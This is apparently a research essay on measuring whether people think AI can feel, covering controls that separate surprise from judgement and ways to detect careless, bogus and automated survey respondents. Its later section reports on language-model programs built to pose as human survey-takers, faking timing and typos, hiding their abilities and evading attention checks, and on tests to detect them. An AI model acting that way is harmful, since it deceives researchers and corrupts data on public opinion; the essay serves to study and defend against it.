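Familiarity can also change ratings for reasons other than a loss of surprise. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year learns what it can do, where it fails and how it responds when challenged, and may come to rate it higher or lower for good reasons. A researcher who removed this change in judgement from the trend would be discarding real public opinion. Growing familiarity also does not guarantee higher ratings. Belief that sentient AI already exists stayed nearly flat in the AIMS surveys from 2021 to 2024.

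## Controls that separate judgement from surprise

### Equally odd facts that have nothing to do with minds

If surprise makes people give lower ratings to any odd claim about an unfamiliar machine, it should also lower their agreement with odd claims that aren't about minds. Researchers can check this with a control item, a question that shares the suspected confound but doesn't involve the concept under study.

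Suppose half the respondents read about an AI on an ordinary office computer, and the other half read about an AI made of glass threads that hangs on a wall like a carpet. Both stories say that the system can run for a hundred years without a repair. Respondents then rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7:

| | Office computer | Glass carpet | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It can feel" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
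| "It can run for a hundred years without a repair" | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The story stipulates the fact about repairs, so anyone who accepts the story should agree with it fully. People hold back a little even for the office computer, and the carpet makes them hold back another 1.2 points. If the same reluctance affects the statement about feeling, it explains 1.2 of the 1.5 points, which leaves

(4.0 − 2.5) − (6.0 − 4.8) = 0.3

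for a judgement about minds to explain. If agreement about repairs had stayed at 6.0, general reluctance would explain none of the drop. If it had fallen by 1.5, there would be nothing left to explain.

The subtraction assumes that the carpet's strangeness lowers both ratings equally. That assumption fails if many people already give the lowest rating. Suppose 40% of people would answer 1 when asked about feeling in the office computer and the others would average 6, which gives the mean of 4.0. Surprise can't lower the 1s, so if it takes 1.2 points off everyone else's answer, the average falls by only 0.72, leaving 0.78 points to explain instead of 0.3.

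The control fact can also have problems of its own. Some readers will doubt the hundred years because glass breaks, which has little to do with surprise. "It can repair itself" would be worse, because self-repair makes the carpet seem alive. A study should therefore use three or four control facts and have separate people rate beforehand how odd each one sounds and whether it suggests a mind. Even then, a shared drop could reflect confusion or distrust of a silly story.

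The remainder is also hard to measure precisely. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the two ratings correlate at 0.3, a study needs about 550 people per story for an 80% chance of detecting a true remainder of 0.3.

Researchers have already used control items in studies of attributed minds, such as the burrito sentences about Acme Corporation. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz asked 58 people whether activity in a certain brain region fully explains pain, on a scale from 1 to 6. The same people answered a parallel question about water and its chemical composition, H2O. The average answer was 4.38 for each question. Without the water question, researchers could have mistaken the gap between 4.38 and 6 for evidence that people find pain mysterious.

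In a later study, Díaz had 60 people read a new text that stressed the differences between pain and brain activity and called the relation between them controversial. Only 47% agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, compared with about 80% before. But this study had no water question, so it can't show whether a text about a controversy among chemists would have lowered agreement about water just as much.

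These examples concern companies and pain, so anyone who stipulates a fact about a strange AI is adapting the method and should pretest it.

### Opposite statements

Researchers can also check for this without a second topic, by asking people to rate both a statement and its negation. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who answers 3 to "it can feel" should answer 5 to "it cannot feel", so the two answers should add up to 8. Suppose the averages for the glass carpet are 2.5 and 4.5. They add up to 7, which suggests that something lowers agreement with both statements. If it lowers both equally, each average is half a point too low, and the corrected rating for "it can feel" is 3.0.

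A sum below 8 can reveal reluctance to agree with anything about a strange system, but this check can miss surprise at the idea that the system feels. Omar answered 2 instead of 4 because software in pain struck him as bizarre. If the same reaction raises his agreement that the software *cannot* feel pain from 4 to 6, his answers still add up to 8.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, raises the sum and can hide the effect of surprise. If surprise takes half a point off each answer and acquiescence adds half a point, the sum is still 8 and neither bias shows. Researchers should therefore ask for the same pair of ratings about a familiar system. A sum of 8.4 for the office computer and 7.0 for the carpet would be better evidence of a surprise effect than the 7.0 alone.

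Negation also causes confusion, because some people overlook the "not" and others need a moment to work out the double negative in disagreeing with "it cannot feel". A respondent who thinks nobody can know whether a machine feels may reject both statements as too confident. That respondent could answer 3 to each, for a total of 6, without being surprised. A separate "don't know" option identifies some of these respondents.

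Díaz used near-opposite statements in a study of 119 people, but to measure opinions about pain and the brain, not to detect surprise. "The feeling of pain is just neural activity" in the brain region averaged 4.66 out of 7, and the statement that pain is a different thing averaged 3.70, for a sum of 8.36. The averages for the two statements about whether neural activity can explain pain sum to 8.57. Acquiescence could explain why both sums exceed 8, the total expected for exact opposites, but these statements aren't exact opposites. Someone can believe that neural activity explains the properties of pain and still think it can't explain what pain is like.

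The correlations within the pairs were −0.48 and −0.45, far from the −1 that perfect opposites would give. Díaz reversed the scores on one statement in each pair and averaged all four, which cancels any tendency that raises or lowers every answer equally. The combined score for believing that pain poses a special problem was 3.78, slightly below the midpoint. The two statements that assert a problem alone averaged 4.02, slightly above the midpoint.

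### Matched descriptions and equally strange creatures

Respondents may also rate a machine low on feeling because they think it can't do what a feeling creature does. Sytsma and Machery criticised the comparison between companies and people, and proposed comparing individuals who are described as behaving and functioning alike. If people still attribute pain to one and deny it to the other, the behaviour in the story can't be the reason. Their vignettes about a robot and a student, who both move coloured boxes, use this design.

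Choosing what to compare with a person is difficult. A company behaves so differently from a person that this alone might explain the difference in ratings, while an android like Data from *Star Trek* is so human that people may treat it like a person. Sytsma and Machery chose a simple robot that doesn't look human. They tested the story on philosophers, expecting most of them to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain. If the philosophers had treated the robot like the student, the story would have been a poor test.

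They concede that their design could have the same flaw they had criticised. Even when the robot and the student do the same things in the story, readers may assume that the student could do much more than the robot outside it.

Keeping the entity the same reduces this problem. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, described a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version its mechanisms are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. In the other, the same inputs can produce different behaviour. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the machine probably has a conscious mental life:

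| | Deterministic | Indeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Second study | 2.71 | 3.98 |
| Third study | 3.08 | 3.71 |

The unpredictable machine scored higher than the predictable one in all three studies, even though it is arguably stranger, since people are used to computers that do the same thing every time. This is only weak evidence against the idea that strangeness always lowers ratings, because Björnsson and Shepherd didn't ask about surprise, and some readers may think a perfectly predictable humanoid is stranger.

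Describing the same behaviour in two entities doesn't make them equally surprising, since a robot that avoids a painful box is odder than a student who does. Researchers could also compare the AI with an equally strange entity of another kind, though this is so far only a proposal. People can attribute feelings to something very strange, as they did with the enchanted chair, but the chair's magical origin makes it a poor match for an AI. A newly discovered sea animal that looks like a sheet of glass would be closer. If people rate it as far below a familiar animal as they rate the glass AI below the office computer, strangeness is a good explanation for both gaps. If they find the animal as strange as the glass AI but rate it nearly as high as a dog, strangeness alone can't explain the AI's low rating.

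Researchers who compare ratings of a machine with ratings of an animal should match the two on how strange it is that such a thing exists, not on how surprising it would be if it had feelings. To match on the second, a researcher would have to pick an animal that people think has no feelings. The ratings of the animal and the machine would then agree because of how the researcher chose the animal.

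### Making the scenario less surprising

A more direct approach is to reduce surprise and see whether the ratings change. Psychologists know several ways to reduce surprise, though mostly from studies that used stories about everyday events.

One control is to supply part of an explanation. Foster and Keane gave 40 people short stories with surprising endings, such as a woman who finds that her wallet is missing. Some versions included a sentence that made the ending easier to explain, such as "her handbag was open". Average surprise on a seven-point scale was 2.90 with such a sentence and 4.41 without it. The drop was larger, from 5.42 to 3.58, for endings that were harder to explain, such as an angry employee who marches into his boss's office to quit and hugs him instead.

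Asking people to write their own explanation, as in the experiment with the turquoise skin, has a smaller effect. When Foster and Keane repeated that comparison with 60 students, writing an explanation lowered surprise from 5.56 to 5.09. But people who had to give three explanations for a fairly ordinary ending found it more surprising than people who gave one (3.75 compared with 3.17), presumably because the third was hard to think of.

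Extra time doesn't seem to help by itself. In another experiment, people paused before reading the ending, and it made no difference whether they thought about the story or counted backwards. But earlier work by Rebecca Maguire and Mark Keane found that helpful information lowers surprise more when people read it before the ending than alongside it. An AI vignette should therefore explain the odd feature before it describes the behaviour respondents will judge.

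#### Does an explanation also persuade?

Despite these results, explanation is an imperfect control because it can change what people believe happened as well as how surprised they are. In the story about the wallet, 35% of people suggested that the woman had dropped the wallet before putting it away, but nobody suggested this when the story included an extra sentence mentioning an open handbag.

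Foster and Keane cite other research which found that explaining a hypothetical event makes people think it more likely. Someone who has to explain how Iris could be in pain may therefore become more inclined to believe that it is. If they then give a higher pain rating, it could be because they are less surprised or because they have persuaded themselves.

Explanations can even create surprise. Foster and Keane mention an example from the education researcher Jonathan Adler, in which two friends watch American football. One barely knows the game and sees nothing odd about a kick until the other explains why it was a strange choice. Similarly, a respondent who has never thought about how chatbots work might find a chatbot's complaint more surprising after an explanation.

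Explaining how a system works is especially risky because it may directly affect judgements about minds. In a thesis on thought experiments about consciousness, Adleberg argues that people who understand a system as a mechanism are unlikely to see it as an agent, and so unlikely to see it as conscious. The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers little support for this for chatbots, since their video about how language models work made no reliable difference to the ratings. But one short video is a weak test, and the ratings were already so low that they had limited room to fall.

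It is safest to explain an odd feature that has no bearing on minds. For the glass carpet, researchers could add that the hospital chose glass because metal interferes with its scanners. This makes the carpet less puzzling without implying anything about what it can feel. A comparison group should read an equally long text that doesn't explain the glass, such as one about the hospital's opening hours.

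Research on household robots suggests what to include. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that does something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher when it should be collecting cups. Explanations that gave the relevant circumstance, such as that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, while those that only named a specific action averaged 1.53. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the useful explanations made the robot less surprising, so a researcher still has to check this in a pretest.

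If the explanation lowers surprise and raises ratings of feeling, while beliefs about the system's abilities stay the same, that is good evidence that surprise had been lowering the ratings. If surprise clearly falls but the ratings don't change, surprise probably wasn't lowering them much. If surprise doesn't fall, the experiment hasn't tested whether surprise affects the ratings.

The number of participants a study needs depends on the method used to reduce surprise. Suppose that each point of surprise lowers a rating by half a point. A text that lowers surprise by 1.5 points, as the partial explanations did, would then raise the rating by 0.75 points, and a study with about 65 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting this. Asking people to write an explanation lowered surprise by only about 0.47 points in the second experiment. That would raise the rating by about 0.24 points,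 which would take more than 600 people per group to detect.

#### Repeated exposure

People also get used to things they encounter often. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more experience to it. This fits the idea that familiarity removes surprise. But frequent users may have learned something that changed their minds, or people who already see ChatGPT as a companion may use it more.

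Random assignment can rule out the last possibility. One group could read a single story about the glass carpet, and another could read five, spread over a week, about its ordinary work in the hospital. The stories shouldn't mention feelings. Respondents should rate feeling only once, at the end, because people who rate the same thing five times may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. This design is also a proposal. The five stories may still teach people something relevant about the carpet, but questions about its abilities can show whether they did.

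A difference between the groups doesn't show which rating is closer to people's real judgement. Fischer and Sytsma similarly argue that when wording changes a judgement, this shows only that the judgement is unreliable, and that researchers need to explain the change before they can prefer one version. Ratings of the familiar version are more trustworthy if people picture the system correctly in both versions and the unfamiliar one merely distracts them, but less trustworthy if repetition has led them to accept things they would otherwise question.

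### Measuring surprise and adjusting for it

Researchers can easily ask respondents how surprised they were and use the answers to remove the effect of surprise from the results. They compare people who reported the same level of surprise, or fit a regression that makes this comparison across all levels at once. The invented Iris ratings showed that this correction can produce the wrong average if surprise is a *result* of the judgement. It can also erase a real difference between two stories.

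Suppose that surprise has no effect on ratings. The story affects people's judgement of whether a chatbot can feel, and the judgement determines both the rating and the surprise:

story → judgement → rating

judgement → surprise

A hundred people read about an ordinary chatbot, and another hundred read about one that closely copies a human brain. The less they believe the chatbot can feel, the more surprised they are by the suggestion that it can, and their surprise rating is always 7 minus their judgement rating.

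| Story | People | Judgement and rating | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Brain copy | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| Brain copy | 50 | 5 | 2 |

The average rating is 2 for the ordinary chatbot and 4 for the brain copy, which reflects a real difference in judgement. But the two groups overlap only at a surprise level of 4, where everyone gave a rating of 3, so the difference is zero after adjusting for surprise. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the brain copy got higher ratings only because it was less surprising. In fact, people were less surprised by the brain copy because they judged it more likely to feel.

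Real surprise ratings are noisier than this, so the adjustment would usually remove only part of the difference. A partial loss may be harder to spot, because the smaller difference looks like a sensible correction.

#### A case from research on free will

In *Not what I expected!*, Murray and Nadelhoffer measured surprise in three studies with 1,516 people. Participants read about psychology experiments in which a cue that people don't notice, or don't think important, changes their behaviour. In one experiment, 92% of people cheated on a word game after subliminal cues about achievement, compared with 21% without them. Participants then judged whether a man in the experiment had free will and was responsible for what he did, and afterwards rated how surprising the results were.

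People who were more surprised attributed slightly less free will to the man but slightly more responsibility, though the link with responsibility was borderline in the first study. A correction for surprise that researchers work out for one question may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

Murray and Nadelhoffer suggest that surprise leads people to revise their view of free will but to defend their view of responsibility. The influence could also run the other way, since a person who has just decided that the man lacked free will might find the experiment more startling as a result. The researchers noticed the pattern after a planned analysis found nothing, then found it again in the data from their first two studies. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show the direction of cause and effect.

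They had also run a pilot study that randomly assigned 619 people to read about a man whom the hidden cue had affected, a man in the comparison group, or a man in an experiment with no mention of a cue. Judgements of free will and responsibility didn't differ detectably between the stories. The pilot didn't test surprise, and the evidence for no difference was weak. Still, even when surprise clearly correlates with people's judgements, a more surprising story may not change the average judgement.

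More elaborate statistics don't necessarily show which of two linked responses influenced the other. Björnsson and Shepherd compared many causal models of their ratings of the humanoid machine. They found very strong evidence of a direct link between judging the machine conscious and judging that it knows right from wrong, but couldn't tell which judgement influenced the other. The same problem arises with surprise and attributed feeling when a study records both at about the same time.

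#### Varying surprise at random

Random assignment settles the direction because respondents' judgements can't affect which text they get. Suppose half the readers learn that hospitals have used glass computers for thirty years, and the other half learn that this is the first one. Surprise is 4 in the first group and 6 in the second, and the ratings of feeling are 3.1 and 2.5. If the text affects ratings only through surprise, each point of surprise lowers the rating by

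(3.1 − 2.5) / (6 − 4) = 0.3 points.

Suppose surprise were only a result of people's judgements, as in the brain copy example. A text that made the scenario less surprising without changing those judgements would then not change the ratings, and the estimated effect of surprise would correctly be zero.

This control is weak because it assumes that the text works only through surprise. Mentioning thirty years of use may also suggest that the technology is primitive, or that somebody would have noticed by now if it could suffer. Researchers can address this by using several texts with different side effects. A second text might explain why the hospital chose glass, and a third might show the carpet in ordinary use. If all three give a figure near 0.3, their side effects are unlikely to be responsible.

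A surprise rating is still useful in such a study because it shows whether the texts had the intended effect on surprise. Researchers can ask only half the sample for this rating, then compare the two halves to see whether the question changes the other answers.

### Questions about understanding, reasons and interviews

Comprehension questions show whether respondents understood the story, and many studies of attributed minds use them. They help separate judgement from surprise because people may misread an unfamiliar story and so answer a different question from the one asked. But excluding people who fail undoes the random assignment, just as dropping readers who reject a stipulation does, and more people may fail when the story is strange.

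Björnsson and Shepherd analysed only people who correctly answered a true-or-false question about how the machine worked. This left 79 of 84 people in their second study and 300 of 327 in their third. Few people were excluded, but how much their exclusion matters depends on the size of the effect. A simple check is to see whether the result holds if the excluded people are assumed to have given the answers least favourable to it.

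In the second study, the gap between the two machines was 1.27 points. If each group had about 40 people, and all five people who failed had read about the deterministic machine and would have given it a 7, the gap would still be about 0.8. In the third study, the gap was 0.63 points, and the 27 people who failed came from four groups. If seven had failed in each of the two relevant groups, and all had given the ratings that would narrow the gap most, it would have shrunk to less than 0.1.

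The worst case is unlikely to be true, but it takes five minutes to calculate and shows how far a result depends on exclusions. Researchers should also publish how many participants failed in each group and the result with those participants included. It is better to deal with misunderstandings before the main study, when researchers can still rewrite the story.

#### Asking people why

Written reasons can show why people gave a low rating. In the study where Díaz's text called the relation between pain and the brain controversial, 26 of the 60 people disagreed that pain is just brain activity. Some wrote that pain is more than brain activity, but others wrote that scientists don't yet understand the brain very well. With the ratings alone, researchers couldn't have told these two views apart.

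Researchers could sort the reasons people give for their answers to a story about AI, separating those like "only living things can feel" from those like "I've never heard of anything like this". Many reasons of the second kind would suggest that surprise affected the answers. But people don't always know why they gave an answer, and someone who was surprised at first may write down an argument about biology instead.

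Sorting the reasons is also hard to do reliably. Two coders agreed with Díaz's own sorting in only 69% and 75% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 and 0.50. Four of the 26 answers fell into both categories. Some answers about machines may belong in more than one category because people have conflicting views. Scott et al. (2023) describe tensions in how people perceive machine consciousness, including one between denial and speculation. A coding scheme should therefore allow several codes per answer, and at least two coders should apply it without knowing which story each respondent read.

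Respondents should give their rating before they are asked for reasons, because explaining a scenario can make it less surprising. A study that asks only some groups for reasons first would create the difference in surprise it is trying to control.

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, such as "Would you say the same if every hospital had one of these?" A respondent who changes their answer may have been reacting to novelty, though some will change it just because the interviewer seems to expect it. Piloting a story in online chats like those of Hansen and colleagues can also show which parts people find hard to believe.

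### A combination for a modest budget

A study with about 900 respondents can include the most useful of these controls. Before it begins, the researcher holds about twenty conversations to find misunderstandings, and has a hundred other people rate the stories and the control facts for oddness. The main study then assigns people at random to three groups of 300:

- a familiar AI with a neutral paragraph
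- an unfamiliar AI with the same neutral paragraph
- the same unfamiliar AI with a paragraph that explains its odd features but doesn't mention minds

All participants rate whether the system can feel and how far they accept three odd facts unrelated to minds. They then answer one question about the system's abilities and two comprehension questions, and give a reason. A random half also rate how surprising the system was, but the researcher doesn't use this rating to adjust the results. Each group should include several matched stories.

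The pattern across the groups is more informative than any one comparison:

| Unfamiliar AI compared with familiar AI | Effect of the explanation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling falls, odd facts hold steady | Feeling stays low although surprise falls | a judgement about minds |
| Feeling and odd facts fall together | Both recover | surprise, or distrust of a strange story |
| Feeling falls, odd facts hold steady | Feeling recovers, beliefs about abilities don't change | surprise at the idea that this AI feels |
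| Feeling falls, odd facts hold steady | Feeling recovers, beliefs about abilities change too | the explanation may have persuaded people |

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, groups of 300 give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.35 points caused by the explanation. To have the same chance of detecting that the drop is larger than the drop for the odd facts, the difference between the two has to be about 0.4 points, assuming again that the ratings correlate at 0.3. Differences between stories make both of these minimum sizes somewhat larger.

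The list leaves out opposite statements because they don't capture surprise at the idea of a machine that feels, which matters most here. A researcher with half the money should drop the familiar AI and keep the two versions of the unfamiliar one, with 225 people for each. That study can't measure how much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar systems comes from surprise, but it can detect a change of 0.4 points or more in a system's rating when the system is made less surprising.

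## Detecting careless, insincere and automated answers

Controls for surprise only help if respondents read the story and answer honestly. Jill clicked through the Iris story without reading it, so nothing in it could surprise her. Other people read the questions but lie, often to qualify for a paid survey, and some answers may now come from computer programs. Careless, insincere and automated answers do the most damage to findings that a small share of the public holds a belief.

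### Why bad answers don't cancel out

Suppose 3% of people believe that AI systems are conscious, and 10% of survey respondents flip a coin instead of reading the question. The attentive 90% add 2.7 percentage points to the "yes" total (0.9 × 3) and the coin flippers add 5 (0.1 × 50), so 7.7% appear to hold the belief. Errors cancel only when as many people wrongly say yes as wrongly say no. Here, 97% of the coin flippers don't hold the belief, so nearly all the wrong answers are "yes".

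The same thing happens on a graded scale. If attentive people average 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 10% of the sample answer at random with an average of 50, the mean becomes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5, almost double the true value. In general, if a share c of the sample gives bad answers that average m, and the true average is t, then

error = c × (m − t).

A belief that half the public holds would survive the coin flippers unharmed. The rarer the belief, the larger the error.

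In the 7.7% example, coin flippers give about 65% of the "yes" answers, so a researcher who describes the age and politics of "people who think AI is conscious" is mostly describing people who didn't read the question. If the share of coin flippers rises from 10% to 15% by the next survey, the "yes" figure rises from 7.7% to 10% even if nobody changes their mind.

Bad answers can also make unrelated beliefs look linked. Suppose 10% of a sample say yes to everything. Among the attentive respondents, 3% think AI is conscious and 20% want legal protection for AI, and the two opinions are unrelated. In the full sample, 83% of those who say AI is conscious will also say they want legal protection for it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Researchers could easily present this difference as proof that belief in AI consciousness drives moral concern.

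### How common bad answers are

Most cheap online surveys use opt-in panels, which people choose to join, usually for small rewards. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2020) found in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* that about 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus. These respondents tended to choose positive answers, so if a survey asks whether AI is conscious, they would inflate the share saying yes more than random answers would.

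More recent figures are higher. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults from November 2024. The survey included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. In all, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

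Errors of this size have already produced a false alarm about a rare belief. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked an identically worded question in January 2024 and got 3%. If bogus respondents chose at random between agreeing and disagreeing, they would have to make up 36% of the young people in the first poll to explain the whole difference. If they agreed with everything, 17.5% would be enough. The lower figure is more plausible, given that 12% of under-30s in an earlier opt-in survey claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

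Pew Research Center's panel is a probability sample, meaning that researchers draw home addresses at random and invite people by post, and nobody can join without an invitation. Pew's *Q&A* (2026) estimates that someone with five automated accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month on average, so they have little to gain from cheating.

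A 2023 study that Mercer cites found that 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics, compared with 1% to 2% of people in probability panels. Langer Research (2026) quotes a study by Pape and Price that also found disengaged respondents to be far less common in probability panels.

Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that probability sampling is no longer a reliable sign of accurate data. They work for Verasight, which runs both probability and nonprobability surveys, and Pew runs a probability panel, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. Enns and Marshall may be right about accuracy in general, since a random sample can still go wrong in other ways. But the evidence clearly favours probability samples for measuring rare beliefs, so a claim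 that 5% of the public thinks AI is conscious needs a probability sample.

### Programs that take surveys

Careless respondents leave traces, but Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that leaves very few. For each run, it gave a language model an invented identity, including age, education level and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. The program waited as long as such a person might need to read the page, then typed its replies letter by letter, with typos.

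The automated respondent failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks and never claimed to have been to the moon. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. It could answer a comprehension question about a vignette, so the usual checks on understanding don't stop it either.

Westwood showed what such a program can do but did not measure how many are answering surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who use a chatbot for some answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain an account on a survey platform on their own. They point out that Westwood tested only the second kind, and that a program with its own account would also have to pass the platform's checks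 on devices and on behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound.

Several studies in 2026 tried to measure how common the problem is:

- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that programs often failed and people rarely did. The share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among those recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.
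- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, gives lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the tool.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for written answers that people had produced with a chatbot's help. In surveys from the summer of 2025, they suspected this of under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk.

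The figures differ partly because the studies measured different things. Xu and Malkin's figure includes anyone who pasted in one paragraph from ChatGPT, even though that person may have answered every rating question personally. MTurk was by far the worst source of participants in all three studies, and it stopped accepting new customers in the summer of 2026. On Prolific, 12 of 200 people failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, compared with 5 of 211 in person, a difference that could be due to chance.

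For now, people are probably a bigger problem than bots. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Litman describes a worldwide trade in survey-taking and says that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English. That could change quickly, because bots are getting better and cheaper.

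#### Why surveys about AI minds are a special case

Careless respondents pull the average towards the middle of the scale or towards yes, while answers generated by a language model pull it towards the model's usual output. On this topic, that output depends on how the developer trained the model to describe itself, so the survey partly measures an AI company's view instead of the public's. The sample gains confident noes if the model was trained to deny having feelings, and cautious middling ratings if it was trained to call the question open.

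Giving a model a human identity doesn't reliably override the effects of its training. Westwood found that his program never endorsed two items on a scale measuring a taste for chaos, whichever identity it was given, and he suspected that safety training was the reason. When the identity does work, the answer is the model's prediction of what such a person would say, and those predictions are poor. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that AI respondents poorly reproduced the results of three real surveys.

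Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of a shift on a related question when they asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Some who failed may have been humans who had used a chatbot and saw nothing wrong with it, so the models' training may not explain all of the difference.

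In vignette experiments, careless respondents shrink the measured difference between conditions, but a program may enlarge it by identifying the purpose of the study and answering accordingly. When Westwood asked his program what a well-known foreign policy experiment was about, it guessed correctly in 85% of runs in one condition and 96% in the other. Suppose human readers rate a silent chatbot 2.5 and a complaining one 3.0 on a seven-point scale. If 10% of the sample are programs that identify the study's purpose and answer 2 and 5, the gap grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

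Someone with a stake in the result could also use programs to answer the survey. If 3% of people hold a belief, 30 programs scripted to express it in a sample of 1,500 would raise the measured share to almost 5%.

### What the checks catch and miss

**Instructed items** tell people what to answer, for example "choose *strongly disagree* on this line". They catch people who don't read at all, though someone who clicks at random on five options still passes one time in five. Experienced survey-takers also know what to look for. NORC, a survey research organisation, notes that trap questions are much less effective at catching people who pay just enough attention to get them right.

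The survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows how little one such check proves. Twelve of 838 members of the public failed it, or 1.4%, which looks reassuring. But the number who fail depends both on how many people are careless and on how many of those the check catches. The published mean for the chance that AI systems already had experiences was 16.3%. If the careless respondents who passed answered that question at random, the mean without them would be:

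| Share of careless people caught | Careless people at the start | Still in the final sample of 825 | Mean without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 3 | 16.1% |
| 20% | 60 | 48 | 14.2% |
| 10% | 120 | 108 | 11.2% |

The 12 failures fit all three rows equally well. Against programs, such a check is almost worthless, since Westwood's failed about one in 600.

**Absurd items**, such as the question about the space station, catch people who say yes to everything. Someone who answers by flipping a coin has only a 1 in 16 chance of passing four of them, but someone who says no to everything always passes, and so did Westwood's program. In a survey about AI minds, questions about the respondent's own life are safer than items like "My toaster has feelings", because a few people sincerely believe that everything has some form of consciousness, and the researcher would wrongly exclude them.

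**Response times** identify people who finish faster than anyone could read the questions. Mercer reports that speed checks miss most bogus respondents. A program can also evade them by waiting before it answers. Unusual timing patterns are weak evidence that a respondent is a program. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers who suspected bots in their Prolific data because of such patterns concede that the patterns weren't enough to show it.

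How people type is more informative than how long they take. The best of Zhang and colleagues' tests looked for text that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. It flagged nobody in the in-person group and every program running without human help, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That program took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, for a $1 reward. Pasting alone is weaker evidence of cheating. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but copying a question isn't proof of cheating.

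Software that checks only the wording of an answer is easier to fool. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily spot simple uses of AI, but do little better than chance when a program simulates a complete person. Combining several clues from the program's behaviour worked better.

**Consistency pairs** ask for the same information twice. Asking for a year of birth at the start and an age at the end catches people who answer at random or forget the false details they gave, but a program that stores its earlier answers passes easily. Excluding people for contradictory opinions, such as agreeing both that an AI can feel and that it cannot, is riskier because it also removes people who haven't made up their minds.

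**Identity verification** is meant to stop fake and duplicate accounts, but it doesn't always stop the fakes, and it doesn't show whether a real person is paying attention. When Mercer's respondents gave their names and addresses for matching against a national list of registered voters, a fair number of bogus respondents still got through, possibly with someone else's details. NORC says that survey companies often verify only their core panel and then recruit elsewhere when they need more people from small groups.

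### What exclusion does to the sample

Mercer compared the responses that remained in the same survey after three kinds of screening. A commercial service did the prescreening by testing people before they started the survey. The order effect is the advantage an answer gets from being listed first, which should be close to zero if people read all the options.

| | Removed | Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average order effect | Harris's lead over Trump |
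|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 0 points |
| Absurd items | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Voter list | 64% | 12% | 9 points | 7 points |

Matching people to the voter list made the data worse because it excluded the half of the sample who refused to give their contact details. Most of them were careful respondents who valued their privacy. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details.

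The last column shows that the other two methods can make an estimate less accurate. Trump won the election by about 2 points, and every kind of screening moved the estimate further from that result. Harris voters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but this was hidden before screening because most bogus respondents claimed to have voted for Trump, perhaps because he had won. Something similar could happen in surveys about AI. Prolific's users are more sceptical about sentient AI than the general public, and careless "yes" answers may partly hide this. If so, removing those answers would make the estimate of public opinion less accurate, even though the remaining answers would be more honest.

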